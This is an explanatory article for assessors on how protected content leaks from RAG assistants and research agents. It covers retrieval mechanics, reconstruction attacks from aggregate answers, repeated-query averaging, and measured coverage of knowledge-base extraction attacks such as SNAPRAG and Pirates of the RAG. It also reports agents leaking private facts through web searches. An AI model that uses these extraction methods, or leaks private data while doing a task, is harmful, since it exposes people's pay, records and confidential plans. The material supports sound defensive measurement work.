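# Information extraction from AI systems through answers, citations and refusals across many queries

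## What these systems hold and what an outsider can see

Information extraction means obtaining content from an AI system without being entitled to it, usually by asking the system questions. The United States standards agency, NIST (2025), lists it in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separately from attacks that disable a system or make it produce harmful material. The target may be a company's internal files, text that a publisher has licensed for limited use, or the hidden instructions behind a chatbot. All of these are protected content, meaning text or facts that the system can use but that a given user may not obtain at all, or may obtain only up to a set amount.

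Long before language models, keepers of statistical databases knew that a person could combine several permitted answers to work out a fact that none of them stated. AI assistants have the same problem with ordinary prose, because they answer questions on any subject in their documents, in wording that nobody at the company wrote or checked beforehand.

### One question, from typing to reply

Suppose a company gives all its staff an assistant that answers from internal documents. The collection holds 1,000 passages, and the assistant retrieves 4 of them for each question. Some staff are not allowed to see certain passages, such as pay reviews, disciplinary files and a plan to shut one of the company's sites. These sizes fall within the range that researchers use. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026)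 compares published experiments that pass between 2 and 20 passages to the model per question. One of those experiments ran on a sample of 1,000 medical records, and others on hundreds of thousands. In the company's case, each question retrieves 0.4% of the collection, so retrieving all of it would take at least 250 questions.

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages in a document collection (the knowledge base) and gives them to a language model to answer from. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

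Indexing happens before anyone submits a query. Software cleans the documents, cuts them into passages (engineers often call them chunks) and runs each passage through an embedding model, a small model that turns text into a vector. A vector is a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then stores the vectors in a database, each linked to its passage.

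Now an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave the company offers. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector. The retriever compares this vector with the vector of every passage, which is the standard method described in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A common measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever ranks the passages by score and returns the top k, here the top 4. The ranking does not depend on whether a passage contains the answer, or on who is asking, unless the operator has built in a check. The retriever returns four passages even when all of them are poor matches, so some operators set a minimum score. A question far from everything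 in the collection then returns no passages.

The software next builds one prompt from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users normally do not see), the 4 passages, and the question. A chat product usually adds the earlier turns of the conversation. The language model reads the whole prompt and writes a reply, so it receives the full text of all 4 passages even if the answer needs only one sentence from one of them. NIST attributes many weaknesses of such products to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. An instruction not to reveal a passage reaches the model as ordinary text in the same prompt as the passage.

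When OpenAI launched a company assistant of this kind, every response included citations, according to OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*. A sidebar showed what the system was looking at while it worked, and afterwards the user saw the sources, the snippets taken from them and links to the originals. The product could also run several searches for one question, so a reply may draw on more than the k passages that a single search returns. A later help page, OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, is less definite about citations, telling users what to do "when an answer includes" them.

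Filters can act at several points along this path. Qi and colleagues test a classifier that rejects suspicious questions before retrieval, a minimum similarity score, an instruction to the model to withhold raw or private text, and an instruction to summarise. Some products also run a second model over the finished reply. The user may see some form of "I can't help with that" in every case. The difference matters to an assessor because a model that has just read 4 passages may have refused because of what was in them, whereas a classifier that reads only the question would have refused whatever the knowledge base held.

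### Where the protected content sits

The knowledge base is the most obvious place an assessor has to consider, and in a company assistant it is also the largest. Bodea and colleagues distinguish private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information, which parties share on the understanding that it stays secret, but they treat the two together. An assessor has some reason to separate them, because revealing that a personal file exists can do harm even if its contents stay hidden, while a product manual is sensitive only for its contents.

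The system prompt also holds protected content. It describes the task and tone, and sometimes contains business rules or security-relevant details that the operator would not publish. NIST notes that companies may regard such prompts as commercial secrets. The system prompt is shorter than a document collection, but the model receives it with every question, whereas it receives a passage only when the retriever selects it.

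The last place is the model itself, which learns from enormous amounts of text and retains some of it closely enough to reproduce it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorisation means that the text is stored in some form in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Extraction means that the model produces the text, and a model can have memorised passages that nobody manages to extract. In experiments from August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of one novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of their attempts on eleven in-copyright books yielded 10% or less. The models they tested are now several generations old and the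 team makes no general claim about books, so the experiments show that commercial models can hold whole works but not how often they do.

An operator can delete a passage from the knowledge base or rewrite the system prompt, but has no such control over what a bought-in model memorised. The source of a leaked item therefore matters, and an outsider cannot identify it from the reply alone. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, show how easy it is to overcount memorised items. They tested three open models whose training data included the archive of the energy company Enron. They looked for real email addresses and phone numbers from that archive, and gave the assistant a knowledge base that contained none of them. They counted an item as memorised only if it was absent from the model's entire input at that moment. In their main experiment, this rule excluded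 29–53% of the raw matches, which the model could have copied from the conversation.

In the same experiments, with retrieval switched on, a system that kept the full conversation history disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many memorised items over ten turns as one that cleared it. These were small, older models, so the ratios may not hold for a current product. An assessor should still record whether the product keeps earlier turns, because a test made of single questions would miss the effect.

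### What the user sees

A signal is anything visible to the user that varies with the protected content. For example, if two copies of the company assistant were identical except that one lacked the plan to shut the site, any difference in what they showed a user who asked both the same question would be a signal. Because language models word their replies differently from one run to the next, the difference may be only in how often something appears across repeated runs.

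An outsider can learn the most from the answer. It can contain the original wording or the facts, and it can also give hints, such as unusual caution about one site but not the others. The citation is a separate signal because software attaches it to the reply, and it may name a document that the answer hardly uses. A file name such as "Site closure, redundancy list" reveals a lot before anyone opens the file. Outsiders can also learn from snippets and progress displays like those in OpenAI's product.

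The remaining signal is the absence of an answer, which can be either a refusal or a not-found reply, given when the search turns up nothing relevant. Both are useless to someone who wants a paragraph of text, so Qi and colleagues leave refusals and other non-answers out when they count successful queries. That is a sensible way to count recovered text, but it misses what the employee learns when questions about an invented site get a not-found reply and questions about the real one get a refusal.

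### Who is asking

The attacker to plan for is an ordinary user, whom He and colleagues describe as someone who can type anything into the application and read what comes back. The user does not know which language model the application runs on, what the system prompt contains, how the retriever works or which documents are in the collection. In this setting, which security researchers call black-box, the user also cannot plant documents, alter the model or break into the database. Attacks that do these things exist, but they need other defences.

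An attacker with only an ordinary user's access can still ask many questions, choosing each one after reading the reply to the last. The query budget is the number of questions they can afford or the product allows. He and colleagues describe the aim as obtaining as many different documents as possible with the fewest queries. Coverage is the share of the protected content recovered after a given number of queries.

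Hiding a system's internals from attackers gives it only limited protection. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, one attack became much less effective when the attacker didn't know the system's embedding model, but attacks phrased in natural language worked about as well either way. A classifier that screened incoming questions blocked most of the attacks but not the one built from ordinary-looking requests for information. It is therefore sounder to define attackers by what they can do and see than by whether their questions look hostile.

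In the company example, the attacker is also a colleague. An employee knows the names of projects and managers and has seen what a pay review looks like. This knowledge helps, as NIST observes that in general the more an attacker already knows, the more they can extract. Bodea and colleagues found that most proposed remedies for leaking datasets deal with personal or sensitive details reaching the system's end users, and far fewer with confidential material reaching unauthorised people inside the organisation.

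### Wording, facts and existence

Verbatim extraction recovers the original wording, as when an employee gets the assistant to reproduce a clause of the closed redundancy plan. Researchers allow for trivial changes. He et al. count a document as extracted when the distance between it and the text in the reply, measured for instance by the number of single-character edits, falls below a set threshold. For claims about training data, the usual minimum is a run of 50 tokens (the units in which a model reads text), or roughly 37 words, because shorter runs can match by chance. Cooper's note disputes a paper that counted runs of five words and reported coverage of up to 85–90% of a book. His objection is sound for running prose, where a phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in many unrelated texts. A minimum length suits a knowledge base less well, since a salary figure may be the whole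 secret and is only one or two tokens long.

Knowledge extraction means recovering facts in paraphrase. The employee learns that about forty people at the site will lose their jobs in March, from a sentence that shares almost no wording with the plan. A check for copied text would not flag that reply, so Qi and colleagues measure both word overlap and similarity of meaning. The field uses the term loosely, and their own title applies "knowledge extraction" to anything taken from a knowledge base, copied or paraphrased.

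Membership inference is finding out whether a particular document or record is in the system. For example, an employee who suspects that a disciplinary file on a colleague exists can ask about it and see the file's name among the sources. Confirming that the file exists does harm even if the employee can't read it. NIST gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where knowing that someone's record is in the data amounts to knowing their diagnosis. He et al. point out that membership inference cannot by itself reveal a document the attacker didn't already suspect was there. This limit offers less protection among colleagues, who tend to have suspicions already.

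### What to write down before testing

None of these leaks can be called large or small until someone has decided what the product owes to whom. Researchers skip this step as well: Bodea and colleagues remark that few of the papers they read state explicitly which form of data leakage they guard against. The person assessing a product should first write down what is protected, from whom, and how much disclosure is acceptable. For the company assistant the record might begin like this:

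| What is protected | From whom | Acceptable disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay reviews and disciplinary files | Staff outside human resources | None, including any sign that a file exists |
| The plan to shut a site | Staff outside the board | None until the announcement |
| A licensed market report | All staff | Facts freely; wording only in short quotations, up to a fixed share of the report per person |
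| The system prompt | All staff | Its general purpose, but not its text |

The middle column depends on existing access rights. OpenAI states that its assistant can reach only what each user is already authorised to view, which would be enough for the first two rows if the company using the assistant had set those rights correctly. Bodea and colleagues warn that in many organisations employees may have unrestricted access to every stored document. Everyone may consult the market report, however, and access rights do not limit how much of it one person takes.

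The last column is the hardest to fill in. For licensed text, Cooper separates the technical question of how much comes out from the legal question of market substitution, which is whether a copy is complete enough for someone to use it instead of buying the original. Measuring how much comes out does not settle the legal question, so the limit has to come from the licence and the people who negotiated it. The limit needs to specify a period as well as a quantity, since an employee allowed ten quotations a day can take ten more the next day.

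## Working out how separate answers add up

Suppose the company with the internal assistant lets all staff see what each team costs, but not what any one person earns. An employee asks for the total pay of a ten-person team and gets 612,000. The employee then asks for the total in the month before the newest member joined and gets 551,000. The other nine members' pay has not changed since, so the employee can subtract to find that the newest member earns 61,000, although neither reply contained anyone's salary.

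A check that inspects replies one at a time would pass both replies, and a stricter minimum group size would not help. Even if the company refused totals for fewer than 500 people, subtracting the total for 999 people from the total for 1,000 would still leave one salary. The figure 551,000 reveals a salary only to someone who has also seen 612,000, so no rule applied to the reply alone can determine whether it is safe to give.

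A record of what each person has asked solves only part of the problem, because the employee may have got the total for ten from a colleague or a printed budget. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* treats a group of colluding analysts as a single analyst, and an assessor should treat colleagues who share answers the same way. The company also can't safely refuse whichever question would complete a subtraction, because a refusal that depends on hidden facts can reveal something about them.

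### Reconstruction from inexact counts

Making the answers less exact protects against a single subtraction. If the assistant rounded every total to the nearest 10,000, the employee would get 610,000 and 550,000, and could conclude only that the tenth salary lies between 50,000 and 70,000. However, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that inexact answers fail to protect against someone who asks enough questions, unless the errors are large.

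A database holds one yes-or-no secret for each of n people, such as whether the person has had a disciplinary warning. The attacker picks a group and asks how many people in it have had one. The database returns the true count plus an error of at most E. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes a version closer to real systems, in which the attacker cannot ask about people by name. The attacker instead defines groups by characteristics they already know for everyone, such as job and start date.

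For example, an attacker might want to learn which of 100 people have had warnings. The attacker can ask how many people in any group have had one, with no limit on questions, but each answer may be off by up to 5. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of 100 yeses and noes that agrees with every answer to within 5. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies. A list that has "no" for 11 people who have had warnings is ruled out, because one of the questions was about exactly those 11 people. The true count is 11, so the answer was at least 6, but the list gives a count of 0, which is off by more than 5. Any list that agrees with all the answers therefore has at most 10 wrong noes and, by the same argument, at most 10 wrong yeses, so it is right about at least 80 of the 100 people. In general, if answers may be off by up to E, the attacker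 gets at most 4E people wrong.

This attack takes 2^100 questions, more than 10^30, so nobody could carry it out. Dinur and Nissim also gave a practical attack, which needs more accurate answers. The attacker asks about random groups, and the number of questions needed grows only about as fast as n. The attacker then uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many inequalities at once, instead of trying every list. This gives each person a value between 0 and 1 such that every predicted count falls within E of the answer received. Finally, the attacker rounds each value to yes or no.

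The practical attack works because a list with many mistakes will almost certainly fail to match the answer for some random group. If a list is wrong about d people, a random group contains about half of them. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, but the list's count still typically differs from the true count by on the order of √d. If every answer is within E of the true count, a list that fits all the answers can miss a true count by at most 2E, so d cannot exceed a fixed multiple of E². Recovering most of the secrets therefore requires errors well below √n, where n is the number of people. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, and answers accurate to within 10 people would leave at most a fixed multiple of 10², or 100, secrets wrong.

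Errors larger than √n do not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues explain that an operator could answer every question from a random half of the records and scale up, which would produce errors of roughly that size. No attacker could reconstruct the half left out, but the answers might expose everything about the half that was used. The number of questions matters as much as the size of the error. Dwork and Nissim summarise the result in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, writing that unless the total number of queries is small relative to the database, preventing a breach takes so much noise that the database becomes almost useless.

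*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes using the attack on Diffix, a commercial system that adds noise to its counts. The target was a set of 73 records, and the noise had a standard deviation of 4, below √73 (about 8.5). The main difficulty was describing random groups, because Diffix added more noise to queries that needed longer descriptions. Cohen and colleagues, some of whom attacked Diffix themselves, believe these were the first successful reconstructions from a commercial system built to protect the underlying data.

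However, according to *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), the theory does not mean that every database can be uniquely reconstructed. Cohen and colleagues note that some kinds of question reveal less, including histograms, which count people in separate categories.

### What carries over to a language model

None of these theorems applies directly to an AI assistant. Dinur and Nissim assume the attacker knows which group each answer covers and how far off the answer can be. The company's assistant reads 4 of its 1,000 passages for each question. If someone asks how many staff have had warnings, it may count only those mentioned in the 4 passages, and nothing limits the error.

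Free text can reveal far more than a count. A count from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most about 6.7 bits of information (log₂ 101). A one-paragraph reply can contain a name, a decision, a date and a sum of money, and the attacker may need no arithmetic. Short answers also add up quickly. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so ten correct ones could in principle single out one passage among 1,000.

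Prose answers, like counts, can be combined by elimination, because each answer rules out some possibilities. Suppose the company has six sites and an employee wants to know which one will close. Replies drawn from documents open to all staff mention lease renewals at three sites, a new production line at a fourth and recruitment for next year at a fifth. The employee can now guess that the sixth site will close. The guess may be wrong, since a site can lack news for other reasons, but it is much more likely to be right than a random one.

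In that example the closure plan never reached the model, and deleting it from the knowledge base would change nothing. An assessor should record such cases separately from leaks of the plan itself. Filters on the plan cannot prevent these cases, so the company would have to reconsider which other documents everyone can read.

A person in conversation can also choose each question after reading the last reply, whereas Dinur and Nissim's random questions don't depend on earlier answers. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (2026) studies a related mathematical problem, and one of its main proofs depends on the attacker being able to adapt questions in this way. As far as its authors know, nobody has yet worked out how well an attacker could do on that problem with questions fixed in advance. For answers in prose, experiments are needed to measure how much adapting the questions helps.

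Language models sometimes give false answers, but these do not reliably protect the underlying data. In the setting that Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007) studied, where each question asks for a random weighted sum of the data, linear programming recovers the data even if up to about 23.9% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong. The attacker need not know which answers are wrong, because they conflict with the rest. False statements in prose can be harder to detect this way, since an invented sentence about one employee may overlap with nothing else the assistant has written. The attacker can ask again to check it.

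### Repeated questions and repeated errors

Suppose the assistant answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently on each run. An employee who asks nine times and takes the majority answer will be right whenever at least five answers are right. The probability of this is the sum, for j from 5 to 9, of C(9, j) × 0.7^j × 0.3^(9−j), where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose which j answers are right. The sum is about 90%.

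Independence is a strong assumption, because repeated runs usually involve the same model reading the same passages. If the relevant passage is out of date, every run may repeat its mistake, and asking again will never average it out. There are also mixed cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the passage is wrong and all the answers with it, and that otherwise each answer is independently right 87.5% of the time. A single answer is still right 70% of the time, but the majority can never be right more than 80% of the time:

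| Number of answers | Majority right, all errors independent | Majority right, some errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

Repetition also lowers the attacker's accuracy when single answers are usually wrong. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of nine independent answers is right only about 27% of the time.

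A test that asks each question once will therefore understate what a patient user can learn. The assessor should repeat questions and record how often the true answer appears, and should check whether the runs share an error before treating nine of them as nine independent pieces of evidence. Repetition also uses up the query budget, since confirming one fact about each of 300 employees with nine questions per employee takes 2,700 questions. Blocking repeated questions would stop this kind of averaging, but not Dinur and Nissim's attacks, which use many different questions about overlapping groups.

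### What a research agent's searches reveal

Information can also accumulate outside the conversation. Research agents are assistants that plan and run their own searches, and some search both the web and a company's files. What an agent reads in a private file can shape its next web query. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outsider could learn from those queries. The title refers to the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information reveal more together than separately.

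The outside observer in this study could be a search provider or anyone else able to read the network traffic. The observer sees all the web queries for one task, in order, but not the private documents, the searches within them, the agent's reasoning or its final answer. The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which one answer helps to form the next question. In one example, the agent looks for the 2020 traffic growth of Lee's Market, a retailer in a set of synthetic company files, and finds that it was 15%. The next question depends on that figure. An observer who sees searches about the retailer's growth, followed by one containing "15%", can infer that the growth was 15%.

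The team chose tasks that would push private facts into web queries, and discarded candidates when a model's trial searches did not contain the linking fact. The results therefore describe a stress test and not the average working day. A language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, played the observer, and the same model judged its guesses at three levels:

- Intent leakage: the observer works out what the agent is researching.
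- Answer leakage: the observer receives a question about the private files and answers it correctly from the web queries.
- Full-information leakage: the observer states a true private fact without such a question as a guide.

The overall rate includes any task in which at least one answer or stated fact fully or partly matched the truth. It can exceed the sum of the answer and full-information rates because those include only full matches. The figures below are shares of 344 test tasks, averaged over three runs.

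| Model running the agent | Tasks solved | Intent | Answer | Full information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 45.8% | 15.4% | 10.4% | 33.4% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 14.6% | 42.9% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 19.1% |
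| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 9.7% |

Gemma4 solved the most tasks and had the lowest overall leakage rate, so good research does not require this much leakage. Chroma's low figures are less reassuring because it solved few tasks and may often have stopped before reaching the revealing searches.

The leakage rates also depend on which model acts as the observer. The team repeated the analysis on 100 tasks with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, as observer and judge. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the overall rate rose from 38.3% to 52.0% and intent leakage rose from 51.3% to 96.3%, on the same web queries. Assessors should therefore use a strong model to do the guessing, and name it when they report a leakage rate.

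Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with different rewards. Rewarding it only for research success raised the share of tasks solved to 59.3%, but also raised overall leakage from 34.0% to 51.8%, as the number of web queries per task rose from 3.8 to 7.4. The team then added a penalty for what each batch of queries revealed alone and for what it added to earlier batches. With this penalty, the model solved 58.1% of tasks and leaked in 6.5%. When the penalty covered only what each batch revealed alone, leakage was 15.1%. This supports judging queries by what they reveal together, but a batch could contain several queries, so the comparison does not show how well checking each query separately would work.

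The model with the full penalty still sent more web queries than the untrained one (5.1 per task), but it named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%. These changes made it harder for the observer to connect a search to the company. Deleting names and other identifying terms that the agent had already read in private files cut the untrained model's leakage to 11.6% and left its success rate almost unchanged. A written instruction to avoid revealing searches was less dependable, since it lowered Gemma4's rate from 9.7% to 1.9% but made no real difference to StepFun's.

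The assessor cannot apply these rates to the employee who questions the company's assistant. The observer in MosaicLeaks never chooses a question, cannot follow up a hint and sees none of the replies. The employee can do all three, but reads only text that has passed through whatever filters the product applies to its answers. The rates also combine secrets that the observer could learn from a single careless query with those that took several queries to work out. If the company's assistant can search the web, the assessor should add the search provider to the list of parties from whom content needs protection.

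### Leakage as a change in belief

Counting recovered facts gives no credit for partial knowledge, such as the employee's good guess about which site will close. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, offer a measure that does. They were concerned with dangerous knowledge in language models, but the definition works for any secret. If the attacker gives the true answer probability p before the exchange and q after it, the leakage is

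q × log(q / p).

Suppose the employee first gives the closing site a probability of 1/6 and ends at 5/6. With base-2 logarithms, the leakage is about 1.9 bits. A rise from 1/600 to 5/600 is also fivefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 bits because the employee still considers the truth very unlikely. To judge a system in advance, Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over the replies the system might give.

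The measure has two drawbacks for an assessor. Somebody has to estimate the starting belief, which varies from one colleague to another. The measure also counts only belief in the protected truth, so it would miss the harm done when an employee becomes wrongly convinced that a colleague has a disciplinary record.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how leakage adds up. If each reply leaks at most ε on average, then k replies leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. The two salary totals are closely dependent, because anyone who knew the tenth salary could calculate one total from the other. Either total alone does little to narrow down that salary, but together they give it exactly. Even without such dependence, a limit of 0.1 bits per reply would allow up to 5 bits over 50 questions.

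A tighter limit on leakage can make the system less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues show this with a mechanism that returns the real reply with probability t and otherwise returns nothing. Its usefulness falls to t times the original. If the worst question would leak 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, then t is 0.05, and 19 out of 20 replies are blank.

They also prove a more general bound for any mechanism that stays within ε. An honest user can expect to learn at most ε plus an allowance from a reply. The allowance is larger when the information the user wants has little to do with the secret, and when the reply makes an attacker more confident of something harmless. The company can protect its pay reviews while withholding almost nothing from someone asking about parental leave. But a manager who needs exact pay totals for the ten-person team before and after its newest member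 joined is asking for figures that reveal that person's salary.

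## Measuring how much of a document collection comes out through answers

Unlike someone looking for a single salary, an employee who wants the company's whole knowledge base can't plan all the questions in advance. They have to get 1,000 passages out of an assistant that reads 4 at a time, without a list of the topics covered. The replies gradually reveal those topics. If an answer about parental leave mentions a relocation allowance, the collection probably covers relocation too, so the employee asks about that next. They can drop subjects that bring only not-found replies.

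### How replies guide the next question

Published attacks automate this loop. *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues) describes a program that keeps a scored list of topics found in the text recovered so far. A topic loses points when it returns passages the program already has. A topic that first appears in new text starts with the same score as the current highest-scoring topic. The program mostly picks high-scoring topics, occasionally tries a low-scoring one, and stops when every score has fallen to zero. It can run on a home computer with freely available models.

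A run of repeated answers does not prove that the collection is exhausted. Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) note in *SNAPRAG* that attackers cannot measure their own coverage, because they know neither the collection's contents nor its size. In their tests, an older program, RAG-Thief, stopped by itself after 350 questions, having recovered only 16.5% of a collection of 1,000 biomedical passages. An assessor can count what came out because they have the collection and the retriever's logs.

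He and colleagues measured how much an attack gains by using earlier replies to choose its next questions. The target system used GPT-4o mini and retrieved 10 of 1,000 medical conversations for each question. They kept the request for the text the same and changed only how the attack chose its subjects. With subjects taken at random from unrelated text, the attack recovered 20.8% of the collection after 100 questions and 32.5% after 300. When it chose subjects based on the conversations it had already recovered, it recovered 28.1% and 54.2%. The gain grew from 7.3 to 21.7 percentage points, so a test that stopped at 100 questions would have understated it.

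### Retrieval and reproduction

A passage comes out only if the retriever selects it and the reply reveals its contents. Either stage can fail while the other succeeds. An employee who asks the same question fifty times may get the same four passages word for word, and learn nothing new after the first reply. Or the retriever may select a new passage on redundancy terms, but the assistant uses only one sentence from it.

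Both patterns appeared when Qi and colleagues tested a Vietnamese medical collection. An attack made of random word fragments got perfect copies of what the retriever returned, but only 7.5 different passages for every 100 returned. IKEA, an attack built from ordinary-looking questions and introduced in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), brought up 24.2 different passages per 100, but its replies scored only 2% for shared wording.

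Qi and colleagues therefore score the stages both separately and together. Suppose a tester sends the company's assistant 10 questions. The retriever supplies 4 passages per question, 40 in total, of which 28 are distinct. The assistant refuses 2 questions and gives informative answers to the other 8, and those answers closely reproduce 14 different passages. The tester counts every passage in the collection as a target.

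| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval effectiveness | Different target passages retrieved, divided by all passages supplied, repeats included | 28/40 = 70% |
| Generation effectiveness | Similarity between the replies and the passages behind them, added up and divided by all passages supplied | 18/40 = 45%, if the similarities add up to 18 |
| Combined effectiveness | Different target passages that the replies reproduce above a set similarity, divided by all passages supplied | 14/40 = 35% |
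| Success rate | Questions with an informative reply and at least one target passage retrieved, divided by all questions | 8/10 = 80% |

In symbols, if R₁ to R_T are the sets of passages retrieved for T questions and D* is the set of targets, retrieval effectiveness is

|(R₁ ∪ … ∪ R_T) ∩ D*| / (|R₁| + … + |R_T|).

Generation effectiveness has two versions. The first compares the wording of two texts using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The second compares their meaning using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A refusal scores zero in both.

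The wording score is easy to misread when the reply is an ordinary answer. If an attack asks for copies, Qi and colleagues compare each copy with the passage it came from. An ordinary answer mixes material from several passages, so they join all the retrieved passages and compare the answer with the whole. Suppose each of 4 passages has 100 words, and the reply copies one of them in full and adds nothing. Every word of the reply matches, but the match covers only a quarter of the joined text. The usual form of the score, which balances these two proportions, is then 0.4. A score of 0.3 could therefore mean a loose paraphrase of all 4 passages or an exact copy of most of one. These are very different results for the company's licensed market report, and the tester would have to read the replies to tell them apart.

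Coverage is the share of the whole collection that has come out, and none of the four measures gives it because none divides by the size of the collection. To find the share that the retriever brought up, the tester multiplies retrieval effectiveness by the number of passages supplied and divides by the number in the collection. In the example this is 70% × 40 / 1,000, or 2.8%. The share that the replies reproduced is 14 out of 1,000, or 1.4%. The tester should also calculate the share for the protected passages alone, because it can be much higher than the overall figure. If the company has 30 passages of pay reviews and 3 of them are among the 14, then 10% of the pay reviews have come out.

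Passages are also a poor unit for comparing products that split their documents differently. Qi and colleagues compared three ways of storing the same documents by counting pieces of private information per token of retrieved text. Fixed-length chunks yielded the least, while documents reduced to short statements of the form "person, relation, thing" yielded the most because they contain almost nothing except facts.

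Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered shares of books that models had memorised in training. This extraction involved no retriever, so those shares do not indicate how fast a knowledge base would leak.

### How many questions full coverage takes

The minimum of 250 questions for the company's collection assumes that every question brings up 4 new passages, which an outsider cannot arrange. If each of an attacker's questions instead brings up 4 passages at random, the probability that a single question misses any given passage is 0.996, so the expected share seen after q questions is 1 − 0.996^q.

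| Questions | Share of the collection seen | Retrieval effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 91% |
| 173 | 50% | 72% |
| 250 | 63% | 63% |
| 748 | 95% | 32% |

Extracting the first half of the collection takes 173 questions, and reaching 95% takes another 575. The attacker does nothing differently, but retrieval effectiveness falls from 91% to 32% over the same period because more and more of the retrieved passages are repeats. A high effectiveness score may therefore mean only that the test was short.

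He and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the number of questions to the size of the collection. They report coverage at the theoretical minimum, which is the number of passages divided by the number retrieved per question, and at three times that minimum. Their attack recovered about 30% of the collection at the minimum even as they varied the number retrieved per question from 5 to 20. Multiples of the minimum are therefore a fairer way to compare products than raw question counts. For the company, 1,000 questions would be four times the minimum.

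These calculations apply to someone who wants the whole collection. The site closure plan may fill only 5 passages, and an employee who already suspects a closure can ask about it directly. Most published tests, including those of Di Maio and colleagues, count any recovered passage towards an attack's success, so the number of questions they report does not show how quickly someone could find one particular document.

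### Results without defences

Coşğun and colleagues attacked collections of 1,000 documents each, as many as the company has passages. The table shows the share that each of three attacks recovered from systems with no added defences.

| Collection | Language model | Passages per question | Questions allowed | RAG-Thief | Pirates of the RAG | SNAPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 2,000 | 16.5% (stopped after 350) | 61.0% | 69.7% |
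| Wikipedia | Phi-3.5 mini | 5 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 53.2% | 68.5% |
| Neural Bridge (mixed subjects) | Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 2,000 | 48.7% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| TREC-COVID (coronavirus research) | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.9% | 92.1% |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1,000 | 77.0% | 41.7% | 96.9% |

The highest figure, 96.9%, comes from the best of five collections, and SNAPRAG could ask ten times the theoretical minimum number of questions to reach it. The standard for success was also generous, since a document counted as recovered if its ROUGE-L score against the stolen copy was above 0.5. A 100-word copy of a 100-word document would pass with 51 words matching in order. He and colleagues, by contrast, required the copy to be within 10% of the original by edit distance.

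SNAPRAG nevertheless did much worse than random draws would have. It needed 997 questions to recover half of BioASQ, which would take 231 random draws. For half of SciDocs it needed 208 questions, compared with 69 random draws. Across the five collections, it needed about 3 to 7 times as many questions as random draws. A likely reason is that a retriever returns the passages nearest to the question, so some passages come up repeatedly while others are rarely the nearest to anything an outsider thinks of asking.

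Imperfect reproduction explains little of the gap. In one test on Neural Bridge, Coşğun and colleagues gave the attack the retrieved passages directly, as if the model had copied them perfectly. The attack still needed 412 questions to reach half of the collection, compared with 453 when it relied on the model's replies. If the company's assistant had no defences and the same ratios applied, an attacker targeting the whole collection would need roughly 500 to 1,200 questions to extract half of it. This is a rough estimate from five small test systems, but it is more realistic than 173.

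Such an attack would be practical in both cost and time. At GPT-6 Sol's listed prices, the tokens the target processed before SNAPRAG had extracted half of each collection would cost between about $7 and $12. This estimate uses token counts from much smaller models, and a newer model might write longer or shorter replies. Based on the average times that Coşğun and colleagues report, each run took 22 to 27 hours on their equipment. Most of that time apparently went to preparing questions, including many that the attack never sent.

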